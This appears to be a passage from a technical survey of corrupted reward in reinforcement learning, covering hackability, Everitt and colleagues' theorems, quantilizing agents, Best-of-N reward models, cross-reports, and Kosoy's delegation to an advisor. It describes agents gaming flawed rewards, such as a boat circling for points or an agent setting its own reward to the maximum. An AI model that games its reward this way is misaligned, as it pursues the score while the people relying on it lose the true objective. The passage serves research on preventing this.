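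This is because, as a reward function changes gradually into its negative, every strict preference between two policies must become a tie before it reverses. The reward function at the first tie reverses none of the original's strict preferences, but it treats as equal at least two policies that the original did not. If all the counts lie on one line, every preference becomes a tie at the same moment, and the reward function at that moment is trivial. The simplest case is a set of two policies, since any non-trivial reward function either agrees with the original about them or reverses its preference.

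Two earlier examples show that unhackability is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning to act optimally. If sensors are known to report 1 − r, the observed and true rewards are as hackable as possible, but the agent can still learn to act optimally. In the haystack environments, the observed reward is trivial and therefore unhackable with any true reward. Increasing an unhackable proxy never lowers the true reward, but the agent still cannot find the good state in these environments.

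A less strict definition of hackability is closer to what designers worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the three-room example, suppose the reference policy spends equal time in each room. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is then about 0.91, and the policy that maximises the proxy earns a true reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense. The boat's score is probably hackable if the reference policy is ordinary racing, because circling in the lagoon, unlike racing, makes no progress along the course.

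To apply either definition, a person must already know the two reward functions it compares. In the top row of the two-room table, the observed and true rewards are identical and therefore unhackable, while in the bottom row they are opposites. A designer who knows the rooms' true rewards can tell these cases apart, but the agent cannot.

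## Assuming that only a few states are corrupt

A designer who knew the true reward would have little left for the agent to learn. Designers more often know something vaguer, for instance that the sensor is right almost everywhere. Everitt and colleagues express this as a limit: at most q states are corrupt. The agent knows q but not which states they are. If q = 0, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and if q equals the number of states, n, the limit excludes nothing. (Designers may also declare some states safe, and q then limits the corruption among the rest, the risky states. The calculations below treat every state as risky.)

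Limiting the number of corrupt states rules out most mirror environments. An environment and its mirror have the same observed reward in each state, but if the true reward is r in one, it is 1 − r in the other. The observed reward is therefore wrong in at least one of them unless r = ½. If each environment has at most q corrupt states, at most 2q states can have a true reward other than ½.

The theorem's bound can still hold when only a few states are corrupt. Suppose rooms A and B both have an observed reward of 1, but the true reward is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other. Every other state has an observed and true reward of ½. The two possible cases are symmetric, and each has one corrupt state. In both, the best policy earns 1 per step and the worst earns 0, so every policy loses at least ½ per step in one of the cases, even with q = 1.

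### A hidden reward

The worst case is worse than that, even when at most one state is corrupt (q = 1). Suppose the agent can move freely between n states and observes a reward of 0 in each. Either all the observed rewards are correct, or one state has a true reward of 1. This is the haystack problem again, and the limit on the number of corrupt states does not exclude it.

The agent sees the same zeros wherever the reward is hidden, so its best worst-case policy is still to spread its time evenly and collect t/n out of a possible t. The minimax regret per step is therefore 1 − 1/n, the same as with no limit on the number of corrupt states.

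Other readings are much less dangerous. The next table assumes 100 states, rewards of 0 or 1, q = 1, and an agent that has already visited every state.

| Number of states that read 1 | Minimax regret per step from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

If ten states read 1, at most one of those readings is false, so an agent that divides its time equally between the ten loses at most a tenth of a point per step. If only one state reads 1, the agent can go there and lose nothing, because if that reading is false, all the others are true and no other state is worth anything either.

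So a single false reading can make the agent lose nearly all the reward it could have had when no state looks good, but only a little when many do. This suggests also assuming that good states are common.

### Easy environments

Everitt and colleagues call a class of CRMDPs easy if it meets three conditions:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps, so there are no traps.
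- In every state, some action lets the agent stay where it is.
- High true rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

The last condition requires that, when the n risky states are sorted by true reward, the k-th lowest has a true reward of at least k/n. The worst state therefore has a true reward of at least 1/n, at least half of the states have ½ or more, and the best has 1. This excludes the haystack case, where all states but one have a true reward of 0.

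Everitt and colleagues admit that an agent usually can't stay put and keep collecting reward, except in toy problems. They think a weaker version of the high-reward condition may hold in many cases, because although rewards are often sparse in practice, there are usually many ways of getting some. They adopt the conditions mainly because they help the agent, which makes any failure more convincing.

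Under the high-reward condition, the average true reward of the n states is at least (n + 1)/(2n), which is slightly more than 1/2. An agent that ignores its readings and spends equal time in every state therefore loses less than 1/2 reward per step, however the readings are corrupted.

### Two agents that fail anyway

Everitt and colleagues then consider two idealised agents. Both start with a prior that gives every environment in the class nonzero probability. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward, and simple forms of Q-learning approach its behaviour in the long run. The CR (corrupt reward) agent maximises expected true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence, so it avoids states whose high observed reward it concludes is probably false. One might expect at least the CR agent to do well when few states are corrupt and the environment is easy.

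Their Theorem 16 shows that it may not. For any q of at least 2, and any number n of risky states that is at least q, there is a class that respects the limit and is easy, but on which the worst-case regret per step of both agents tends to

1 − 1/n.

True rewards in this class run from 1/n to 1, so no policy could do worse.

The case of six states shows how this happens. From any state, the agent can go to any other or stay. It visits all six and finds these readings:

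| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if every sensor works | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward in the bad case | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The RL agent settles in state 6, as does a CR agent that assigns a higher probability to working sensors than to faulty ones. In the bad case, state 6 gives a true reward of only 1/6, while the state that looks worst gives 1, so both agents lose 5/6 of the available reward at every step. The bad case belongs to the class because it has two corrupt states and its true rewards are the same six numbers in a different order, so high rewards are as common as before.

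A prior that makes the CR agent more suspicious of its sensors does not help. If the agent distrusts the highest reading and prefers state 5, it does badly in an environment where state 5 is worth 1/6, state 1 is worth 1, and the other readings are correct. If it prefers state 1, perhaps because it expects the sensors to be reversed, it loses 5/6 per step when all the sensors work.

For the CR agent, the theorem assumes a prior under which, in at least one environment, the agent prefers one state to all others after visiting every state. The only priors that fail this condition are so even that the agent's top-ranked states always tie.

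The proof uses q = 2, with one state whose observed reward is too high and one whose observed reward is too low. A class with at most two corrupt states also satisfies every larger limit, so the proof covers all q above 1.

The theorem leaves out q = 1, where the six readings in the table would be safe to follow. Some state must be worth 1, and if the only reading of 1 were false, the state really worth 1 would be corrupt too, making two corrupt states. Ties are still a problem. If the readings are 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 5/6, 1 and 1, one of the two states that read 1 may be worth only 1/6. A CR agent whose prior favours one of them even slightly will settle there, and if it picks the wrong one, it again loses 5/6 per step.

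Theorem 16 covers only two agents, each of which commits to a single favourite state, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem covers every policy. With six states, an agent that spends equal time in each loses at most 5/12 per step, exactly half of what the two agents in the theorem can lose, and the ratio is the same for any number of states. But when all the sensors work, the RL agent loses nothing in the long run, while the equal-time agent may still lose 5/12 per step. Someone who is confident in the sensors could reasonably prefer the RL agent.

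### Choosing at random among high readings

A natural compromise is to use the observed rewards to make a shortlist and then choose from it at random. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her "quantilizer", announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picks a random action from the top few percent instead of the best one. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them with equal probability and stays there. If at most q of n states are corrupt, the environment is easy, and δ = 1 − √(q/n), the agent's regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))², or about 0.06 when 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. The bound holds because the list contains at least a share √(q/n) of all states, so at most a share √(q/n) of the list is corrupt, and the other listed states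 have a true reward of at least 1 − √(q/n).

The paper's proof omits a small step. The high-reward condition is about true rewards, but the agent lists states by their observed rewards, so it may leave out some good states whose observed rewards are too low. The bound still holds because a corrupt state whose observed reward is too low cannot also be one whose observed reward is too high.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the share of corrupt states grows. With 1 percent of states corrupt, the bound is 0.19. Above roughly 9 percent, it is worse than the 0.5 that an agent can guarantee by spending equal time in every state. For six states and q = 2, the bound is 0.82, hardly better than the 0.83 of Theorem 16.

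Even when the bound is small, the agent has not learned the true reward. It draws once and keeps the result. If the draw is unlucky, nothing it observes afterwards will reveal this, and its regret will keep growing at the same rate for as long as it runs.

No other policy can learn the true reward either. In the example where two states have observed reward 1, the two possible environments have the same observed rewards, and the best return in each is 1 per step. No state's true reward, summed over both environments, exceeds 10/6, the total for the state with observed reward 5/6. The bound for pairs of environments is therefore ½ (1 + 1 − 10/6) = 1/6 per step. So the class is not learnable, although it is easy and each environment in it has at most one corrupt state.

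The square root in the guarantee comes from a trade-off. Suppose 1,000 states have observed rewards of 1/1,000, 2/1,000 and so on up to 1, and one of the high rewards may be false. An agent that chooses evenly among the top m states loses about m/2,000 on average by including states with lower rewards, and up to about 1/m because one of the m may have a true reward of 0. Increasing m raises the first loss and reduces the second. The total is smallest when m is about 45, at roughly 0.045 per step. With four times as many states, the smallest total would be half as large.

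A similar square root turns up in work on language models. One common way to improve a model's answers, called Best-of-N, is to generate N of them and keep the one that a reward model, a program trained to score answers, rates highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's quality by ε², its average squared error over the answers that the language model tends to produce. If a thousandth of those answers have scores that are wrong by a full point and the rest are correct, ε² is 0.001. They prove that for any method of choosing an answer, there is a case where it falls short of some comparison policy by at least

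¼ √(C ε²).

C measures how much more strongly the comparison policy favours particular answers than the language model does, and the result requires C to be at least 16. If all answers are equally likely under the language model and the comparison policy picks evenly from the best sixteenth of them, C is 16. With ε² = 0.001, the unavoidable loss is then about 0.03.

Generating more answers doesn't remove this loss and can add to it, since a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. When Huang and colleagues used Best-of-N on a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. They also give an algorithm that limits how strongly it favours high scores. Its accuracy did not fall in this way, and they prove that its loss matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

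### When the conditions fail

Most agents can't earn reward by staying in one state, so the randomising agent has to choose among policies instead of states. Choosing uniformly at random among all high-scoring policies would not work. If a corrupt state is easy to enter and leave, thousands of policies may score well by passing through it, and the agent would mostly be choosing between routes to that state.

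Everitt and colleagues therefore match each candidate policy with a set of states that supply its observed reward, and require that these sets do not overlap. A policy that relies on many states is more likely to be selected, because it would be a bad choice only if many of those states gave false readings. The resulting bound is 1 − δ(1 − q/m), where m is the total number of states in the sets and δ is roughly the observed reward per step that each policy must earn. If the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, δ is close to 0 and the bound is close to 1.

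They describe this agent as a theoretical device, impractical because it would have to evaluate every policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* treats a related problem, in which the reward function contains an unknown penalty whose expected size is limited under some reference behaviour, such as a human's. An algorithm can compute a suitable policy for this problem in polynomial time.

The boat race may be a favourable case because circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than finishing the course. Everitt and colleagues speculate that an agent willing to give up about 20 percent of its score could choose from many winning policies. An agent that can set its own reward signal to the maximum might have to give up far more.

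The direction of the errors also matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies an agent that has a flawed reward and a set of human demonstrations, and imitates only the demonstrations that score best on that reward. If the flawed reward can overrate behaviour by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount, this method gives the best possible guarantee. If the limits are reversed, the best guarantee comes from either imitating all the demonstrations or maximising the flawed reward, and never from anything in between. The hidden reward is an underrating error, so selecting for high observed reward does not help the agent find it.

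### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the randomising agent on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning did badly, which has one good tile, and on versions with two or four. Each good tile is worth 0.9. The corrupt tile again has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and walking into a wall earns 0.

The experiments compared three kinds of agent, with 100 runs of a million steps for each setting. The Q-learner took a random action 10 percent of the time. A softmax version was more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value. The randomising agent used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table gives the average true reward per step, and its last two rows are calculated for comparison.

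| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Randomising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Randomising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Randomising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Equal time on every tile | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.224 |
| Even choice among tiles that read 0.9 or more | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.720 |

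Q-learning and softmax both spent most of their time on the corrupt tile and did worse than an agent that ignored its readings would have. With two or four good tiles, the randomising agent did far better. But its results varied widely between runs, because a run that ended on a good tile earned about 0.9 per step and one that ended on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. Even with four good tiles, a random choice with equal odds picks the corrupt tile one time in five.

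With one good tile, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the good one and the corrupt one, so an agent that chooses evenly between them should earn about 0.45 at every threshold. The agent with threshold 0.2 came fairly close. At 0.8 it earned 0.049, as if it had ended on the good tile in about 5 runs out of 100 instead of 50. Bad luck can't plausibly explain that gap, so the program must have differed from the agent that the theorem describes. Everitt and colleagues remark that the best threshold varied with the number of good tiles, but they do not explain the shortfall. Their shorter conference version includes only the results for four good tiles, where different thresholds do "give similar results".

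The grid also fails the high-reward condition, since most of its tiles are worth 0.1. For one corrupt tile in 25, the recommended threshold is 0.8, and the theorem would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 per step. The guarantee requires at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, and no version of the grid has more than four, so the experiment illustrates how the agents behave but doesn't test the bound.

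Carey tested the demonstration-based method on three harder tasks, with mixed results. In one, a pinball video game, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalised. The method beat an agent trained to maximise the flawed reward in all three tasks. It was clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations only for a simulated hopping robot with a flawed reward for leaning forward, and then only when it imitated the top 1 percent of demonstrations. It did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applies.

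## Using states known to be safe, and rewards reported from elsewhere

Even with a limit on the number of corrupt states, the agent doesn't know which states are corrupt. Designers can sometimes identify particular states where nothing distorts the reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a lab where the designers have made virtually certain that the reward is not corrupted. In such a safe state, the observed reward is the true reward, while all other states are considered risky.

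### A safe state as a fallback

Suppose the lab is known to be safe and has an observed reward of 0.3, while the shower has an observed reward of 1. The agent can be sure that the lab's true reward is 0.3, but it has learned nothing about the shower's, because any true reward in the lab can occur together with any true reward in the shower. With more safe states, the agent would learn more true rewards, but still not the shower's.

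Let m be the highest true reward among the safe states. An agent that can reach a safe state with reward m and stay there collects m per step, however corrupt the other states are. No policy can collect more than 1 per step, so the agent's long-run regret is at most 1 − m per step.

If there are at least two risky states with arbitrary corruption, the agent usually can't do better. Suppose it can move freely between states, n of which are risky, and spends a share x of its time in the risky ones. Then it spends x/n or less in at least one of them. If that state has true reward 1 and the other risky states have 0, the regret per step is at least

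1 − [(1 − x)m + x/n].

The part in brackets is a weighted mean of m and 1/n, so the regret is at least 1 minus the larger of the two. The agent can achieve this figure by staying in the best safe state if m is above 1/n, and otherwise by spreading its time evenly over the risky states. With 100 risky states, a safe state worth 0.9 reduces the minimax regret from 0.99 per step to 0.1, while one worth 0.01 makes no difference. (With a single risky state, mixing can help, as it did for the house robot choosing between the kitchen and the shower.)

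This guarantee doesn't depend on the rewards observed in risky states. It doesn't hold for an agent that maximises observed reward, because that agent leaves a lab with a true reward of 0.9 for a shower with an observed reward of 1.

The designers may not know m in advance either. If the class allows every safe state to be worth 0, the worst-case regret over the class is as high as it would be without safe states. Everitt and colleagues chose not to assume high rewards in safe states because that assumption would make the problem too easy. In the class they use to prove Theorem 16, every safe state has the lowest possible reward, so the two agents in that theorem fail however many safe states there are.

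When an agent can't earn reward by staying put, the designers can find its guaranteed reward by setting the reward of every risky state to 0 and solving the resulting MDP. This gives the same kind of cautious policy that Kazemipour and colleagues use for rewards the agent never sees. For example, if a robot has to spend three of every four steps in risky rooms and spends the fourth in a safe lab with reward 0.9, its guaranteed reward averages only 0.225 per step.

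### Reports on other states

Everitt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what they call self-observation, meaning that an ordinary reinforcement learner sees a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower's reading is far too high, the agent can't detect the error from what it sees in other states, unless it has some reason to expect similar states to have similar rewards.

But a robot in the kitchen could ask a person there what showering is worth. To model this, Everitt and colleagues replace the corruption function with a collection of observed reward functions, one for each state. In state s the agent sees a pair

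(s′, R̂_s(s′)),

where s′ is a randomly chosen state, possibly s itself, and R̂_s(s′) is the report on its reward that the agent gets in s. The report is blank if s offers no information about s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which all reports on other states are blank.

The corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. A state is corrupt if at least one report the agent can receive there is wrong, and safe if the designers know that all of them are right. As before, at most q of the risky states are corrupt.

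Theorem 19 in their paper gives a condition under which the agent can learn every true reward. It must be able to reach every state from every other in a finite expected time, and for each state s′, it must be able to receive reports on s′ in

- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

A report from a safe state is always right. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent has reports on the reward of s′ from 2q + 1 different states, at least q + 1 reports are right. The right reports all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. With ten corrupt states, for example, 21 reports on each state are enough.

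Voting alone can work only if fewer than half of the states are corrupt. But if one state, the lab, is known to be safe and provides reports on every state, the agent can learn the whole true reward function even if every other state is corrupt. The lab's own reward then doesn't matter, whereas it determined the guarantee for an ordinary learner.

For an ordinary learner, the only state with a report on s′ is s′ itself. The condition then requires either that s′ is safe or that 1 > 2q, which holds only when q = 0. So the theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning only when there is no corruption.

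The proof uses a very inefficient agent that wanders at random until it has received every available report in every state. The expected time is at most

4D|A|^(2D)|S|³,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the best route. With ten states, four actions and D = 3, this is about 49 million steps. An agent that knew its way around and could stay put would need only a little over 300, since collecting ten randomly drawn reports takes about 29 steps per state.

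Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary MDP, for which there are algorithms whose regret grows only slightly faster than √t, so the class is learnable. Everitt and colleagues show that the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward under its prior, also succeeds. If it kept losing a constant amount per step in some environment, its average regret under the prior would eventually exceed that of the wandering agent. This is impossible because no policy has a higher expected true reward under that prior than the CR agent. The same agent had nearly the maximum possible regret in Theorem 16, where it lacked the data that the reports provide here.

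### Two states and one possible fault

The paper's example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. In both states, the agent receives the report that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. In each state, an ordinary learner sees only the report on that state. The table lists the states that would have to be corrupt for each pair of true rewards.

| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states needed, own rewards only | Corrupt states needed, reports on both |
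|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | State 2 | Both |
| 1 and 1 | State 1 | Both |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, three of the four possibilities survive for the ordinary learner and only one survives with cross-reports.

The example doesn't meet the condition of Theorem 19, which requires more than 2q = 2 reports. The reward can still be determined because the two reports agree, and they could both be false only if two states were corrupt, which q = 1 rules out. In general, q + 1 matching reports are enough to determine a state's reward, and having more than 2q reports guarantees that at least q + 1 will match.

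The ordinary learner also does better than the count suggests. State 2 is an optimal choice in all three of the learner's remaining cases, so the learner loses nothing by going there.

Reports from two states are not always enough to determine the true rewards. Suppose that in state 1 the agent receives the report that state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0, while in state 2 it receives the opposite report. Either state could be the corrupt one, so the true rewards are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Every policy has a worst-case regret of at least ½ per step, as in the two rooms. A third state with reports on both would break the tie.

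Everitt and colleagues mention that a slightly weaker condition would be enough if the agent identified the corrupt states and ignored them. With q = 1, for example, one report that the agent can prove false identifies the only corrupt state. The agent can then trust every report it receives in other states, even when it has only one report about a given state.

### When all the reports are wrong together

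Cross-reports do not remove the need for a limit on corruption. Suppose that in every state, the agent can get a report on the reward of every state. With a hundred states, it could get 10,000 reports that are consistent with one another but all wrong. Reversing all the true rewards while leaving the reports unchanged still gives a mirror environment, so the bound of one half still applies.

Agreement between reports is therefore good evidence only if the reports don't share a source of error. This condition plausibly holds for a faulty sensor. A short circuit caused by water depends on where the robot is standing, and it disappears when the robot walks into the kitchen. But if the person the robot asks wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the robot will get the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the hall and the lab. All of these states, including the lab, are then corrupt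 by the definition above.

The boat race has the same problem. If the boat could check the game's score for the lagoon from elsewhere on the course, it would get the same high number as in the lagoon. Reports could correct this only if they came from something other than the score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different assumptions from those used for sensor faults.

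### Handing decisions to an advisor

A trusted person can also help by acting instead of reporting. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, studies an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor, who then chooses the action. Both the observed reward and the advisor may be unreliable in corrupt states. The agent starts in an uncorrupted state, and Kosoy assumes that in every such state:

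- Whatever the advisor might do leads to another uncorrupted state.
- The advisor never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward available in the long run.
- The advisor takes a nearly optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.
- At least one nearly optimal action is certain to keep the agent out of corrupt states.

The agent also has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor, one of which is true. The hypotheses may differ on which states are corrupt, but any two must assign the same reward to a state that is uncorrupted under both.

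Under these assumptions, Kosoy proves that some policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount of order

(1 − γ)^(1/4)

per step, where γ multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. If n = 1/(1 − γ) is the agent's planning horizon, the total regret is of order n^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the loss is 0.1 per step for a horizon of 10,000 steps and 0.01 for a horizon of 100 million. It tends to zero as the horizon grows, although the designers have to tune the policy to the horizon beforehand.

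In each hypothesis, the agent replaces the corrupt states with a trap that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, and before acting it checks that the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If no suitable action passes this check, it delegates to the advisor. As long as the true hypothesis has not been dropped, the agent does only what the advisor might do, so it never enters a corrupt state.

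Suppose the house robot considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the shower works and is worth 1. Under the second, the shower is corrupt and the kitchen, worth 0.6, is the best place to be. With ε = 0.1, the advisor goes to the shower more than a tenth of the time if it works and never if it is corrupt. The robot delegates to the advisor and watches. After the advisor has stayed out of the shower 44 times, the odds that the shower works have fallen to less than a hundredth of what they were. If the advisor goes in even once, the robot knows that the shower works.

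The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply here because the advisor behaves differently in the two environments, which gives the agent different observations. The agent may need to watch the advisor for only a small fraction of the horizon. With five hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 100 million steps, the bound in Kosoy's proof is about 4,200 expected delegations, excluding some low-probability cases.

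Kosoy's fourth assumption rules out any hypothesis in which the shower's sensor is broken but the shower really is worth 1, because the robot would then lose 0.4 reward per step by avoiding corrupt states. An ordinary learner with a safe state has a regret of up to 1 − m for the same reason, and Kosoy in effect assumes that this loss is close to zero.

Kosoy calls the requirements on the advisor "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", since they assume that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe. Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where only the advisor sees the reward, had stronger requirements. Its advisor had to be so averse to corruption that it acted as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way afterwards. MIRI, where Kosoy was a research associate, reported that a 2019 paper on delegation left out the results on corruption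 for lack of space.

### Does this just mean staying away?

Rohin Shah discussed the 2019 paper in the Alignment Newsletter and judged it unrealistic to expect a human advisor to avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally. Kosoy replied in the comments on that issue in June 2019 that delegation also deals with agents that hack their own reward, because such an agent does not know the true model of corruption. Shah answered that this didn't feel like much progress if the guarantee requires the advisor never to explore anywhere that reward hacking could occur.

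Kosoy answered that the algorithm is meant to keep the agent out of such states, and asked whether anyone would want it to explore a state where something had scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards. Shah agreed that it should not, but objected that the agent needs to start with the right hypotheses and that an advisor may not recognise a dangerous action. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips might build a complicated gadget without the advisor realising that it was a self-replicating robot. Kosoy imagined an advisor who acts on complicated plans only after writing down the reasoning, so that the AI would have to justify its own plans in the same way, but conceded that this defence was not enough by itself.

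Shah also asked whether the method adds any safety beyond having a person review every action, or just requires fewer reviews. Kosoy said the current version more or less just requires fewer reviews.

Shah's description of the guarantee seems right, since the agent is safe only because the advisor never goes anywhere dangerous. The result still has some value, because such an advisor can make a nearly optimal choice only one time in ten and still train an agent that does so almost always.

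Kosoy hoped to relax this requirement by limiting how far the agent's policy may depart from the advisor's, using a measure similar to the infinity-Rényi divergence. That divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same course of events under two policies. Suppose the advisor ends up in a corrupt state in one run out of a million, and no course of events is more than 100 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the advisor's. The agent then ends up in a corrupt state in at most one run out of 10,000.

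The choice of measure matters a lot. Developers of language models commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over what the agent does instead of taking the largest value. A KL limit of the same size, ln 100, would let the agent end up in a corrupt state in about 38 percent of runs.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) shows that a KL limit no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if it keeps the agent close to a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, rather than to that person's actual policy. Kosoy's 2017 algorithm also predicts its advisor, but its check is stricter. A Bayesian prediction averages over hypotheses, so it gives some probability to an action that only a few of them allow. Kosoy's agent instead delegates if even one remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action.

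## Knowing the form of the corruption

Designers without a safe state or a reliable advisor may still know something about how their sensor goes wrong. To make the true reward learnable, this knowledge must at least rule out the mirror of every environment where the agent's choices greatly affect the true reward. An environment's mirror has the same sensor readings but reversed true rewards.

### A known rule

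The strongest assumption is that the designers know the corruption function. If it is invertible, so that different true rewards always give different readings, the agent can undo it. Suppose a worn sensor shows the square of the true reward r. A reading of 0.49 then means a true reward of 0.7, and after taking square roots the agent faces an ordinary MDP. The mirror environment would need a sensor that shows (1 − r)², so the designers can rule it out.

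A known corruption rule still loses some information if it is not invertible. If a sensor is accurate up to 0.8 but shows 0.8 for anything higher, an agent that goes to the state with the highest reading loses at most 0.2 reward per step. The sensor in the shower always shows 1, so its reading gives no information about the true reward there.

Designers may know only the general shape of the corruption function. Suppose the function is unknown but increasing, and is the same in every state. A higher reading then always means a higher true reward, so an agent that can stay in any state can safely choose the one with the highest reading. An agent that cannot stay in every state may still choose badly. For example, suppose a robot can either stay in a room worth 0.6 or alternate between rooms worth 1 and 0. Staying earns 0.6 per step, and alternating earns an average of 0.5. If the sensor squares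 the rewards, the average reading is 0.36 for staying and 0.5 for alternating, so the robot wrongly chooses to alternate.

Averages keep their order if the rule has the form a + b × true reward, with b above zero. The agent doesn't need the values of a and b, only the sign of b, which is enough to exclude the mirror because the mirror's rule has slope −b. Gupta and Joshi's formula for automatic checkers has this linear form, with b = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. They also summarise experiments by Rad and colleagues in which language models that write code learned when b was positive, learned nothing when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative.

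### Errors of limited size

A weaker assumption is that the observed and true rewards never differ by more than some number e. Over t steps, the observed total Ĝ of any policy is then within et of its true total G. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest observed total and π* the one with the highest true total. Then

G(π̂) ≥ Ĝ(π̂) − et ≥ Ĝ(π*) − et ≥ G(π*) − 2et.

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher observed total than π̂. So an agent that maximises observed reward loses at most 2e per step once it has learned the readings and the transitions.

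An environment and its mirror can both satisfy this assumption, but only if every true reward is within e of ½, because each reading must be within e of both R(s) and 1 − R(s). Even the worst policy then loses little per step. With e = 0.05, for example, two rooms may both read 0.5 while one is worth 0.45 and the other 0.55. An agent that picks the wrong room loses 0.1 per step, and one that splits its time evenly loses 0.05. No policy can guarantee a loss below 0.05 per step, so the class is not learnable in the strict sense.

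Everitt and colleagues rejected this assumption because all their examples violate it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object to it on similar grounds in *Correlated Proxies*. They found that in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Errors that stand out

A few very large errors may be easier to deal with than many moderate ones, because they look out of place. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a class of CRMDPs. The designers supply a distance between states, which limits how much the true reward can change from one state to another. Two states conflict if their readings differ by more than the distance between them. A state's violation score is the number of states it conflicts with. (The total size of the conflicts can serve as a score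 too.) A CRMDP is "spiky" if it meets three conditions:

- At least one state is not corrupt.
- The true rewards of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.
- Every corrupt state, scored against the uncorrupted states alone, has a higher score than any uncorrupted state has when scored against all states.

The following procedure then finds the corrupt states:

1. Score every state against all the others and sort the states from the highest score to the lowest.
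2. Take the next state on the list and score it again, this time only against states not yet marked as corrupt.
3. If the new score is above zero, mark the state as corrupt and go back to step 2. If it is zero, stop.

By the third condition, all the corrupt states come first on the list. The procedure can't stop before it has marked them all, because each one conflicts with at least one uncorrupted state, and the uncorrupted states are still unmarked. Once it has marked them, the remaining readings are all true rewards, which never conflict, so it stops at the next state.

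Suppose five states in a row have true rewards of 0.1 to 0.5, the reward can change by at most 0.1 between neighboring states, and the observed reward in the first state is 1.

| State | True reward | Reading | Conflicts with | Score | Score once state 1 is marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
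| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The procedure marks state 1 and stops at the next state it checks. State 2 has a true reward of 0.2 and is one step away, so the agent can also infer that the true reward of state 1 is between 0.1 and 0.3. State 5 is therefore the best choice, although the agent never learns the exact true reward of state 1.

The mirror of this environment has true rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. It meets the first two conditions, because these rewards change just as gradually and the reading in state 5 is correct. It fails the third because state 2 would now be corrupt, and its reading of 0.2 does not conflict with the 0.5 in state 5, the only uncorrupted state.

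The procedure uses only the readings and the distances, so two spiky environments that share both must have the same corrupt states and the same true rewards in all other states. An environment and its mirror can therefore both be spiky only if every uncorrupted state has a true reward of exactly ½.

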